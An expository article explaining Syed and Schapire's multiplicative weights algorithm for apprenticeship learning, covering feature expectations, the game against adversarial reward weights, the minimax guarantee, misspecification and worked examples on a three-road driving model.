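# Multiplicative weights for choosing adversarial reward weights in apprenticeship learning

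## Learning from an expert when the reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the apprentice, learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The apprentice has no access to the reward, the numerical score that separates good behaviour from bad. It is given only a list of what the reward depends on, which for driving might be speed, collisions and leaving the road, without the weights that set how much each counts. It must still do about as well as the expert, or better, whatever those weights are.

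Syed and Schapire introduced an algorithm for this problem, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) and proved a guarantee for it. MWAL treats the unknown reward weights as if an opponent chose them. In each round, it shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert, and the apprentice plans again using the new weights.

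### The decision problem

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $D$ over starting states, a transition function $\theta(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s)$ that assigns a number to each state.

*Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010), a doctoral thesis that extends the 2007 work, uses a simulated car on a busy three-lane highway as its running example. Each state records the positions and speeds of all the cars. The actions are moving left, moving right, speeding up and slowing down. The transition function covers everything that can happen next, including what the other cars do. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything needed to predict the future without knowing the earlier history.

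A policy $\pi$ is a complete prescription for acting. It assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

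Given $R$, standard methods such as value iteration find a policy with the highest possible value. MWAL uses such a method as a subroutine.

### Why the trade-offs are hard to write down

Choosing $R$ is often difficult. Syed wanted the simulated car to drive as fast as possible while avoiding other cars, so he assigned +10 for each time step at high speed, +5 at medium speed, 0 at low speed and −100 for a collision. The optimal policy for these rewards drove off the road and stayed there. When he added a penalty of −50 for driving off-road, the car returned to the road but began hitting other cars. His fourth set of rewards produced acceptable driving.

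| Attempt | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road driving per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Medium | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The simulator was small enough for Syed to confirm by hand that medium was the fastest safe speed. He could not have done this in a larger environment, and on a real road the failed attempts could have been disastrous.

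Researchers have the same difficulty in published work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward. They judged that 13 of the papers rewarded the car for following hints about how to drive, such as keeping near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of for the outcomes that matter. A penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

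The apprenticeship framework starts from the observation that people find it easier to name the relevant factors than to price them against each other. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently and still did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

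$$R(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w^*_i\, \phi_i(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ numbers that describe state $s$. The apprentice can compute $\phi(s)$ but does not know the reward weights $w^*$. In Syed and Schapire's version, each feature lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Their driving simulator has three features, and higher values are better for each. Speed is 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The collision feature is 0 when the car touches another car and 1/2 otherwise. The off-road feature is 0 when the car is on the grass and 1/2 otherwise.

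Assuming a linear reward loses very little generality in principle, since a separate feature for each pair of state and action can express any reward, as Abbeel and Ng pointed out. But the list of features then becomes as long as the table of rewards that the designer was unable to fill in. With a short list, the designer has to choose the features instead of the weights, and the list is useful only if it is complete, because an omitted feature gets no weight under any $w$. For driving, Knox and colleagues' candidates include progress towards the destination, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, likewise note that identifying suitable features in advance can be difficult.

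### Feature expectations

Linearity makes it possible to separate what a policy does from how much anyone cares about it. Substitute the weighted sum into the definition of value and take the constant weights outside the expectation:

$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, w^*\cdot\phi(s_t)\right] = w^*\cdot E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right] = w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature over the whole run. Syed and Schapire call the term somewhat misleading because these are totals over time, not expected values at a single moment.

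This example uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and two invented policies for the three-lane road. One always drives fast, stays on the road, and has a 50% chance of touching another car at each step. The other drives at medium speed and touches nothing.

| Policy | Speed | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with contacts | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Medium, no contacts | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, both policies have value 5.83. If speed has weight 0.6 and the other two features have weight 0.2 each, the fast policy has value 7.5 and the other policy has 6.5. If collisions have weight 0.6 instead, the fast policy has value 4.5 and the other has 5.5. The table of feature expectations is the same in all three cases, and we can compute it without knowing $w^*$.

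### What the apprentice has to achieve

Write $\pi_A$ for the apprentice's policy and $\pi_E$ for the expert's. The goal is

$$V(\pi_A) \ge V(\pi_E) - \varepsilon$$

for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, where the true, unknown $w^*$ determines both values. The expert need not be optimal. Since value depends on a policy only through $\mu$, it is enough that the feature gap, the apprentice's feature expectation minus the expert's, is at least $-\varepsilon$ for every feature. Any average of those gaps with non-negative weights is then at least $-\varepsilon$ too.

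This is easier than finding out what the expert wants. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell gave early methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The answer is not unique, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward that is equal in every state makes every policy optimal. An apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations avoids this ambiguity, since its value equals the expert's under all candidate weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that close feature expectations guarantee comparable performance even when the recovered reward is wrong.

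A program can instead copy the expert by learning a direct map from states to actions, but it then needs an example, or a good basis for generalising, in every state it may reach. Abbeel and Ng compared a simple copier with an apprentice that used features, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried reward. The copier repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had a recorded example and moved at random elsewhere. The apprentice came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. The test favoured the apprentice, because the reward really was linear in the 64 features and the apprentice already had the transition probabilities, which the copier did not use.

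Matching has its own drawback, as the same authors' driving experiment shows. One of them drove a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The apprentice reproduced every style. For the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. An apprentice that matches a bad driver also drives badly, whereas one that satisfies the inequality above can do better than the demonstrator, because the inequality sets only a lower limit.

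### Measuring the expert

The apprentice cannot look up $\mu_E = \mu(\pi_E)$. It estimates this vector from $m$ recorded trajectories, each a sequence of the states the expert passed through, by adding up the discounted features along each trajectory and averaging:

$$\hat{\mu}_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\phi(s^i_t)$$

Estimating from recordings introduces two errors. The first arises because recordings stop after $H$ steps, while the definition covers infinitely many. Discounting makes the missing tail small, and a length of $H \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_H(1-\gamma)}$ keeps this error below $\varepsilon_H$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_H = 0.1$, 47 steps are enough.

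The other error is chance, because the expert meets different traffic on each run. Abbeel and Ng controlled it with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its mean. For features between 0 and 1, their argument puts every component of the estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\,(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}$$

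For three features, $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.5 on a scale that runs to 10, and 95% confidence, this comes to 958 trajectories. For 300 features it comes to 1,879, so 100 times as many features require only about twice as many trajectories. The bound covers the worst case, and much less data can be enough in practice. Each of the driving styles above came from a single two-minute recording.

### Mixed policies

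MWAL returns a mixed policy, which is a probability distribution over ordinary policies. The apprentice draws one policy at the start and follows it throughout. If it chooses between the two driving policies in the table with equal probability, its feature expectations are the averages of theirs: 8.75 for speed, 3.75 for collisions and 5 for the off-road feature. If it instead drew again at every step, the car would get into traffic situations that neither policy produces, and its feature expectations could be quite different from these averages.

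When the reward is known, a lottery over policies has no advantage, since the best policy in it does at least as well as the lottery does on average. A lottery helps when the reward is unknown, because it can balance a policy that is strong on one feature with a policy that is strong on another.

The lottery chooses among deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state. There are finitely many of them, but four actions and a hundred states give $4^{100}$, about $10^{60}$, which is too many for any algorithm to list.

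### Zero-sum games and regret

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, we can score the first player's loss as 1 for a defeat, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a win. The first player tries to minimise this loss and the second tries to maximise it. A table of losses, with a row for each of the first player's moves and a column for each of the second's, describes the whole game. Either player may also randomise, and one who picks each move with probability 1/3 has an expected loss of 1/2 against any opponent.

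A player's regret over many rounds of such a game is their total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose that over ten rounds the opponent plays Rock six times, Paper twice and Scissors twice. Always playing Paper would have given a total loss of 3. Randomising evenly gives an expected loss of 5, so the regret is 2, or 0.2 per round. A no-regret algorithm chooses moves so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

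### Where the method came from

Algorithms of this kind are older than apprenticeship learning. Hannan developed one in the 1950s, but it required knowing the whole game table in advance. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) generalised Littlestone and Warmuth's prediction method into a rule for playing repeated games. The player keeps a weight for each row and, after each round, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the loss the player would have incurred by choosing that row. The player needs to observe only those losses, and the number of columns can be very large. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, gives the full account, with guarantees that hold for any opponent and after any finite number of rounds.

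Abbeel and Ng introduced the apprenticeship framework in 2004 and gave two algorithms for matching the expert's feature expectations. The simpler one is the projection algorithm. In 2007, Syed and Schapire combined apprenticeship learning with the multiplicative weights method for solving games. In their game, each row is a feature and each column is a deterministic policy. There are few enough features for the algorithm to keep a weight for each. The policies are far too numerous to list, but a standard planning method can search them.

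The formulation remains in use. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) still uses the linear reward and the feature expectations. Junca and Leiva pose apprenticeship learning as a min-max problem over policies and cost functions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a game between a reward player and a policy player by bounding the regret of each.

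## The game between the policy and the reward weights

The apprentice has to do at least as well as the expert under the true weights $w^*$, which it does not know. Syed and Schapire ask instead how well it can do under the worst weights. Write $\psi$ for a mixed policy. Their objective is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\left[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\right]$$

where $\psi$ ranges over all mixed policies and $w$ over all lists of $k$ non-negative weights that sum to one. The bracket is the apprentice's value minus the expert's, supposing that $w$ were the true weights. The formula describes a game with an order of play. The policy player commits to a mixed policy, the weight player sees it and picks the weighting that makes it look worst, and the game value $v^*$ is the best result the policy player can secure. The true $w^*$ is one of the weightings on offer, so a mixed policy $\psi^*$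 that attains the maximum satisfies $V(\psi^*) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^*$. If $v^*$ is not negative, the apprentice has reached its goal.

### Three roads

Suppose a driver picks one of three roads at the start and stays on it. The two features are speed and safety. The figures below are per-step averages, which are feature expectations multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

| Road | Speed | Safety | Speed gap | Safety gap |
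|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Expert's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Road A scores lower than the expert if only safety counts, and road B scores lower if only speed counts. An apprentice that must choose a single road can guarantee at best a tie, which it gets by copying the expert. But an even mixture of A and B averages 0.6 on both features, 0.1 more than the expert on each. The mixture therefore beats the expert by 0.1 under every weighting, because any weighted average of 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.1.

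No other mixture guarantees more. The two gaps add up to 0.2 on road A, 0.2 on road B and 0 on the expert's road. For any mixture they therefore add up to at most 0.2, so the smaller one cannot exceed 0.1, and $v^* = 0.1$ in per-step units. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ converts this to the units of $V$, which gives 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The gain is an average over the random choice of road. On any single trip the driver takes A or B and scores lower than the expert on one feature.

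### The game matrix

The same objective fits into a table like the one for Rock-Paper-Scissors, with a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy. Each entry is a feature gap:

$$G(i,j) = \mu_i(\pi_j) - \mu_{E,i}$$

With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, the matrix has $k$ rows and $|A|^{|S|}$ columns.

If the mixed policy puts probability $\psi_j$ on policy $\pi_j$, the payoff is

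$$w^{\top} G\,\psi = \sum_i\sum_j w_i\,\psi_j\left(\mu_i(\pi_j) - \mu_{E,i}\right) = w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E$$

The last step works because the probabilities $\psi_j$ sum to one, so averaging the constant $\mu_{E,i}$ over the columns leaves it unchanged. The expert contributes only a list of $k$ numbers, which are subtracted from every column, and is not a player in the game.

Syed and Schapire restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that sum to one because both players in a matrix game must choose probability distributions. Abbeel and Ng had allowed weights of either sign, with absolute values summing to at most one.

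Neither player has to read the whole matrix. Once $w$ is fixed, $w\cdot\phi(s)$ is an ordinary reward function, and planning with it gives the policy player's best response. The expert's term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect this choice. The weight player needs only the $k$ feature gaps of the given mixed policy $\psi$.

### Why the worst weighting falls on one feature

Take a mixed policy and call its gaps $g_1,\dots,g_k$. The payoff $\sum_i w_i g_i$ is a weighted average of these numbers. It can never be lower than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when that feature has all the weight. The inner minimum is therefore a minimum over features:

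$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{i}\,\left[\mu_i(\psi) - \mu_{E,i}\right]$$

So the apprentice that plays $\psi^*$ is ahead of the expert by at least $v^*$ on every feature. If two features tie for the smallest gap, as in the road example, any split of the weight between them is equally bad for the apprentice.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same step to bound how much worse a policy can do than a demonstrator. The worst case puts all the allowed weight on the feature where the two differ most. Because that bound allows negative weights, exceeding the demonstrator on a feature can count against a policy as much as falling short, whereas with non-negative weights only falling short can.

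Putting all the weight on a single feature is the right choice for a weight player who moves second, but it can be a poor choice for one who moves first. If all the weight is on speed, the policy player takes road A and gains 0.4. If the weights are equal, roads A and B each yield a gain of 0.1 and the expert's road yields none, so the policy player can gain at most 0.1. We found the same value with the order of play reversed.

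### Why the game value is never negative

Syed and Schapire prove in four steps that the apprentice can always secure at least a tie with the expert. This is not obvious, because the expert may be very good and may also randomise its actions within a state, whereas the apprentice mixes only deterministic policies.

1. Swap the order of play. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in any finite matrix game where both sides may randomise, $\max_\psi\min_w w^\top G\psi = \min_w\max_\psi w^\top G\psi$. Half of this is easy, since a player who moves second has seen the other's choice and cannot do worse for knowing it. The other half, that the knowledge is worth nothing, is the substance of the theorem.
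2. Fix a weighting $w$. In the swapped game the weight player has already moved, so the policy player faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the known reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$.
3. Every such process has a deterministic optimal policy. Its value under $w$ is at least that of any other policy, randomised ones included, and therefore at least the expert's. So $\max_\psi\,[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E] \ge 0$ for this $w$.
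4. The choice of $w$ was arbitrary. The smallest of a collection of non-negative numbers is non-negative, so $v^* \ge 0$.

The third step may use a different policy for each weighting. In the road example, it uses A when speed has more than half the weight and B when safety does, and each does badly under the opposite weighting. The minimax theorem is needed to get from these separate policies to one mixed policy that works under all weightings. The policy player must be able to randomise, because a player who must name a single road gets 0 when moving first and at least 0.1 when moving second, so the order of play matters.

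The proof holds even if the expert is incompetent or has no goals. How far $v^*$ lies above zero depends on the signs the designer gives the features, and $v^*$ can be exactly zero.

In practice, the apprentice uses the estimate $\hat\mu_E$ in place of $\mu_E$. If each component of the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, each entry of the matrix changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the game value. The game the apprentice solves may therefore have a value slightly below zero.

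### When the apprentice cannot do what the expert does

The third step of the proof requires that, for every weighting, the apprentice can find and carry out a policy at least as good as the expert's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questions this condition in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay about Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. He imagines teaching a program to play a video game from a human's example, with the score as one of the features. The human sometimes collects a star, which the program cannot learn to do. The part of the algorithm that proposes rewards may then settle on rewarding stars, since collecting one identifies the player as human. A program trained to get stars may end up with very few points, even though it could have scored as well as the human.

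The same thing can happen in the game against the weights. If we add a third feature for stars to the road example, and the expert averages 0.2 on it while the apprentice gets 0 on every road, then each column of the matrix has −0.2 in the star row. No mixture can raise that entry, so $v^* = -0.2$, which the weight player attains by putting all the weight on stars. Worse, the objective no longer separates good policies from bad ones, because road A, road B, the expert's road and the even mixture all have −0.2 as their smallest gap and are therefore all optimal.

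Syed constructs a similar case by adding a fourth move, Bomb, to one side of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Bomb beats everything, so every strategy for the other side is worst-case optimal, including always playing Rock. But playing the three moves evenly earns a draw on average whenever the opponent doesn't use Bomb. Syed's remedy is a lexicographic rule that makes the smallest entry as large as possible, then, among the strategies that achieve this, makes the second smallest as large as possible, and so on. On the roads, this rule picks the even mixture, with gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2.

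The remedy stops working if the apprentice can occasionally reach the star. Suppose a fourth road circles the star and sometimes reaches it, with a gap of −0.15 on all three features. Its smallest gap is better than −0.2, so it becomes the only optimal choice, with or without the lexicographic rule. Compared with the even mixture, the apprentice loses 0.25 on both speed and safety to gain 0.05 on stars. If the true weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the even mixture would have beaten the expert by 0.07, while circling the star does worse than the expert by 0.15.

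Christiano proposes changing the demonstration. The human looks at the rule, which for a linear model can mean reading the coefficients, and then plays for a high score without collecting stars. In the game with the original three roads, this would lower the expert's star average to 0. If the expert's other averages stayed the same, every mixture would tie with the expert on stars, and $v^*$ would rise from −0.2 to 0. The optimal mixtures would then be those that do not fall behind the expert on speed or safety, including the even mixture. He expects this approach to be harder when people and programs move through the game in quite different ways, because a human may then struggle to play like the program at all.

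Such mismatches are common in robotics. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the examples of a self-driving car that cannot read hand gestures at a junction, a humanoid robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's, and a robot arm whose dimensions change with wear. They call the resulting loss misspecification error, and point out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce it. For a learner that knows the transition function and has finitely many policies, they prove a bound on how bad it gets. With high probability, the policy their algorithm returns falls short of the expert by at most

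$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi}\,\lVert d^{\pi} - d^{\pi_E}\rVert_1$$

plus a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits, and the double bars add up the absolute differences between two such distributions. A small mismatch therefore has a limited cost. But the distance can be as large as 2, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound carries information only when some available policy comes within 1/3 of the expert.

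A mismatch between what the expert and the apprentice can see is more dangerous, because the apprentice may not notice it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) poses the same game with the sign reversed and works through an example. A driver watches the tail light of the car in front, accelerates when that car is not braking and holds back when it is. The outcome is good exactly when the action fits what the front car does, so the driver always gets a good outcome. The apprentice learns from drone footage that does not show the tail light. If the front car brakes half the time, any policy that cannot see the light gets a good outcome half the time, and the true game value is −0.5. But every action in the footage was followed by a good outcome, so an apprentice that estimates the effects of its actions from the footage concludes that any policy would do as well as the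 expert.

Syed and Schapire's assumptions exclude this case because their apprentice sees the full state and knows the transition function. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) states that a learner can always imitate an expert if both choose from the same set of policies, and that difficulties begin when the two sets differ.

### Is it right to plan against the worst weights?

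Real rewards are not adversarial. For example, a car owner's preferences do not shift towards whatever the car does badly. Syed and Schapire justify assuming the worst case in one sentence, saying that since $w^*$ is unknown, "maximizing for the worst-case is appropriate".

The objection fails in one respect. A policy that beats the expert under the worst weighting beats the expert under every weighting, so this guarantee does not depend on an opponent choosing the weights. The apprentice's task was to do well whatever the weights are, and the weight player is a way to check that it does.

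Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that worst-case methods produce overly cautious behaviour. They include among these methods a later algorithm by Syed and colleagues that solves this same game by linear programming. A vacuuming robot, for example, may refuse to cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and a car that attends only to unlikely disasters may never merge onto a busy motorway. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) used worst-case planning to keep a simulated robot out of lava it had never met in training, but they concede that the same caution would steer it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

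These examples are mainly evidence against planning for the worst *absolute* reward, whereas this game measures performance relative to the expert. If the expert merges and makes progress, an apprentice that waits on the slip road has a negative gap on progress, and the weight player will put all the weight on that feature. When the apprentice can match the expert, the optimal mixed policy has no negative gap on any feature, so it cannot be more timid than the expert in any way the features measure. Brown and colleagues note that performance relative to a baseline is the better objective when a good baseline policy is available.

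Subtracting the expert's feature expectations also removes an arbitrary choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that worst-case planning depends on where each feature has its zero, although that point is usually meaningless. For example, if we leave out the expert and maximise the lower of the two feature averages, the even mixture of roads is optimal, with 0.6 on both features. Subtracting 0.6 from every speed reading changes nobody's preferences, but it makes road A optimal, because speed is then the lower feature for every mixture except road A alone, where both features are at 0.3. If we subtract the expert's averages, the shift cancels and the gaps between the policy and the expert stay the same. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested several reference points, the average feature counts from the training environment worked best. The expert's feature expectations play a similar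 role here.

By optimizing for the worst case, the apprentice gives up some of the gain it could have had. Any mixture of roads A and B that puts between one third and two thirds of its probability on A has no negative gap, so it meets the original goal. The worst-case objective selects the most balanced of these, the even mixture. If speed really has a weight of 0.8, the mixture with two thirds on A, which also never does worse than the expert, beats the expert by 0.16, compared with 0.1 for the even mixture.

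Information about the weights can recover part of this. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) restricts the adversary to rewards consistent with the information the agent already has from experience or demonstrations. If the designer in the road example is sure that speed has a weight of at least 0.6, road A's worst-case gain is 0.16, and road A alone becomes optimal. This guarantee depends on the designer being right, since road A does worse than the expert if the speed weight is below one third.

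Brown and colleagues replace the set of possible weightings with a probability distribution. Their method scores a policy by a blend of its average performance and its conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the speed weight is 0.8 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1. Road A beats the expert by 0.28 in the first case and loses by 0.14 in the second, for an average gain of 0.238. The even mixture gains 0.1 in both. If the risk term covers the worst tenth of cases, road A is the better choice when average performance makes up more than about 63% of the score. The distribution has to come from earlier tasks or from Bayesian inference on the demonstrations, and the choice of policy is sensitive to it. If the two cases are equally likely, road A's average gain drops to 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 that the even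 mixture gains under any distribution over these two cases.

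## The multiplicative update, step by step

The game matrix has far too many columns to write out, so MWAL approximates the optimal mixed policy by playing the game for $T$ rounds. In each round, the weight player chooses a weighting, the policy player plans a best response to it, and the weight player adjusts the weighting based on how that policy compares with the expert.

### The algorithm

Syed and Schapire's procedure takes as input the Markov decision process without its reward function, the $k$ features, the estimate $\hat\mu_E$ of the expert's feature expectations, and the number of rounds $T$. It then runs as follows.

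1. Set $\beta = 1/\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}\right)$ and give every feature the same starting weight, $W(i) = 1$.
2. Divide by the sum: $w(i) = W(i)/\sum_j W(j)$.
3. Plan a policy $\pi_t$ that is optimal for the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$.
4. Compute its feature expectations $\mu(\pi_t)$.
5. Rescale each feature gap: $x(i) = \left((1-\gamma)\left(\mu_i(\pi_t)-\hat\mu_{E,i}\right)+2\right)/4$.
6. Multiply $W(i)$ by $\beta^{x(i)}$.
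7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until $T$ rounds are complete.
8. Return the mixed policy that gives probability $1/T$ to each of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$.

The base $\beta$ is a number below 1, chosen to keep the regret bound small. With the step size $\eta = -\ln\beta$, step 6 multiplies $W(i)$ by $e^{-\eta x(i)}$.

Step 6 never raises any $W(i)$, since $\beta$ is less than 1 and $x(i)$ is not negative. The further the apprentice is ahead of the expert on a feature, the larger $x(i)$ is and the faster that feature's weight falls. After the division in step 2, the features on which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert have a larger share of the total weight than before.

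### A run on the three roads

In the road example, road A has per-step gaps of +0.4 on speed and −0.2 on safety, and road B has the reverse. With two features and $T = 100$, $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{0.01386}) \approx 0.8947$ and $\eta \approx 0.1113$.

In the first round both weights are 0.5. Roads A and B both earn 0.6 per step, compared with 0.5 for the expert's road, and we let the planner choose A. The rescaled gaps are $(0.4+2)/4 = 0.6$ for speed and $(-0.2+2)/4 = 0.45$ for safety. Step 6 multiplies the speed weight by $0.8947^{0.6} \approx 0.9354$ and the safety weight by $0.8947^{0.45} \approx 0.9511$. Dividing each result by their sum gives weights of about 0.4958 for speed and 0.5042 for safety.

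That small shift changes the plan. Under the new weights, road B is worth 0.6025 per step and road A 0.5975, so the policy player takes B. The rescaled gaps are now 0.45 for speed and 0.6 for safety. Over the two rounds, each $W(i)$ has shrunk by the same factor, $\beta^{1.05}$, so the weights return to exactly 0.5 each.

| Round | Speed weight | Safety weight | Road | Average speed gap so far | Average safety gap so far |
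|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4958 | 0.5042 | B | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A | +0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4958 | 0.5042 | B | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A | +0.103 | +0.097 |
| 100 | 0.4958 | 0.5042 | B | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The planner keeps alternating between policies A and B. Each is worse than the expert on one feature, but the returned mixture picks A and B with equal probability and beats the expert by 0.1 on both features, which is the game value for this example. How the planner breaks ties doesn't matter here, because if it picks B in an odd round, it picks A in the next.

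The result also holds when the planner makes small errors. In round 2, road B is better than road A by only 0.005 per step, so a planner with an error of 0.012 might choose A again. But each further choice of A moves more weight to safety and adds about 0.005 to the difference. After three choices of A in a row, the difference is about 0.015, which is larger than the planner's error, so the planner has to switch to B.

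The weights in this run give no information about the true reward. The algorithm does not take the true weights $w^*$ as input, so its weights stay close to one half whether the true speed weight is 0.8 or 0.1. A rising weight on safety means only that the apprentice's recent policies did worse relative to the expert on safety than on speed.

### What a round costs

Steps 3 and 4 take nearly all of the computing time. Step 3 is ordinary planning with a known reward. If the planner uses value iteration, it sweeps repeatedly through the states and, for each action, averages the values of the possible next states. With 100 states and four actions, a sweep takes about 40,000 multiplications. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 66 sweeps are enough to reduce the error a thousandfold, which takes fewer than three million multiplications.

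A process of this size has about $10^{60}$ deterministic policies. The planner picks the best action in each state separately, using its current estimates of the following states' values, so it never compares whole policies. A linear program over the full game matrix, the standard way to solve a small game, would need a variable for every column.

For step 4, Syed and Schapire propose solving $k$ systems of linear equations, one for each feature, each with one unknown per state. The program can instead solve a single system for the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The feature expectations are then the sums of the feature values over all states, weighted by those visits, as Syed shows in a slightly more general form. In a large environment, the program can simulate the policy and average the results.

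The remaining steps take a few operations per feature, so a full run takes $T$ times as long as planning and evaluating one policy. The program stores $k$ weights, the feature expectations of the latest policy and the list of policies found so far.

Syed and Schapire extended the guarantee for the multiplicative weights method to allow a nearly optimal policy in step 3 and nearly correct feature expectations in step 4, the two steps that take the most computation. Any reinforcement learning method can therefore serve as the planner, including methods designed for environments too large for value iteration.

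### Two kinds of normalisation

Dividing by the sum in step 2 makes $w$ a probability distribution, as a matrix game requires. The division does not affect which policies are optimal for an exact planner, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves its optimal policies unchanged. It matters for an approximate planner, whose error tolerance is a fixed amount of value. If the weights were all close to zero, every policy would be within the tolerance.

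Dividing regularly also prevents numerical underflow. With 100 features and a million rounds, the raw weights $W(i)$ would shrink to about $e^{-1515}$ when the gaps are small, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A version of MWAL in Syed's thesis avoids this by replacing the weights with their normalised values in each round, although Syed describes the change as entirely cosmetic. It produces the same sequence of $w$ because dividing all the weights by one number preserves their ratios.

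The rescaling in step 5 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1. Every feature lies between −1 and 1, so its discounted total lies between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying a gap by $1-\gamma$ gives a per-step gap between −2 and 2, and adding 2 and dividing by 4 gives a number between 0 and 1. The regret bound needs this range because its proof replaces the curve $\beta^x$ with the straight line $1-(1-\beta)x$, and the line is above the curve only when $x$ is between 0 and 1. If a simulated estimate of $\mu_i(\pi_t)$ falls outside the possible range, the program can trim it to the nearest possible value, which never increases the error.

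### The weights in closed form

Write $g_s(i)$ for the feature gap in round $s$, in unscaled value units. After $t$ rounds, step 6 has multiplied the starting weight of 1 by $t$ factors:

$$W_{t+1}(i) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\beta^{x_s(i)} = e^{-\eta t/2}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\eta(1-\gamma)}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_s(i)\right)$$

The factor $e^{-\eta t/2}$ comes from the constant 2 in step 5. It is the same for every feature, so it cancels in the division by the sum:

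$$w_{t+1}(i) = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{\eta(1-\gamma)}{4}\sum_s g_s(i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\eta(1-\gamma)}{4}\sum_s g_s(j)\right)}$$

The proof needs the 2, which has no effect on the weights. Dividing by 4 makes each change in the weights smaller.

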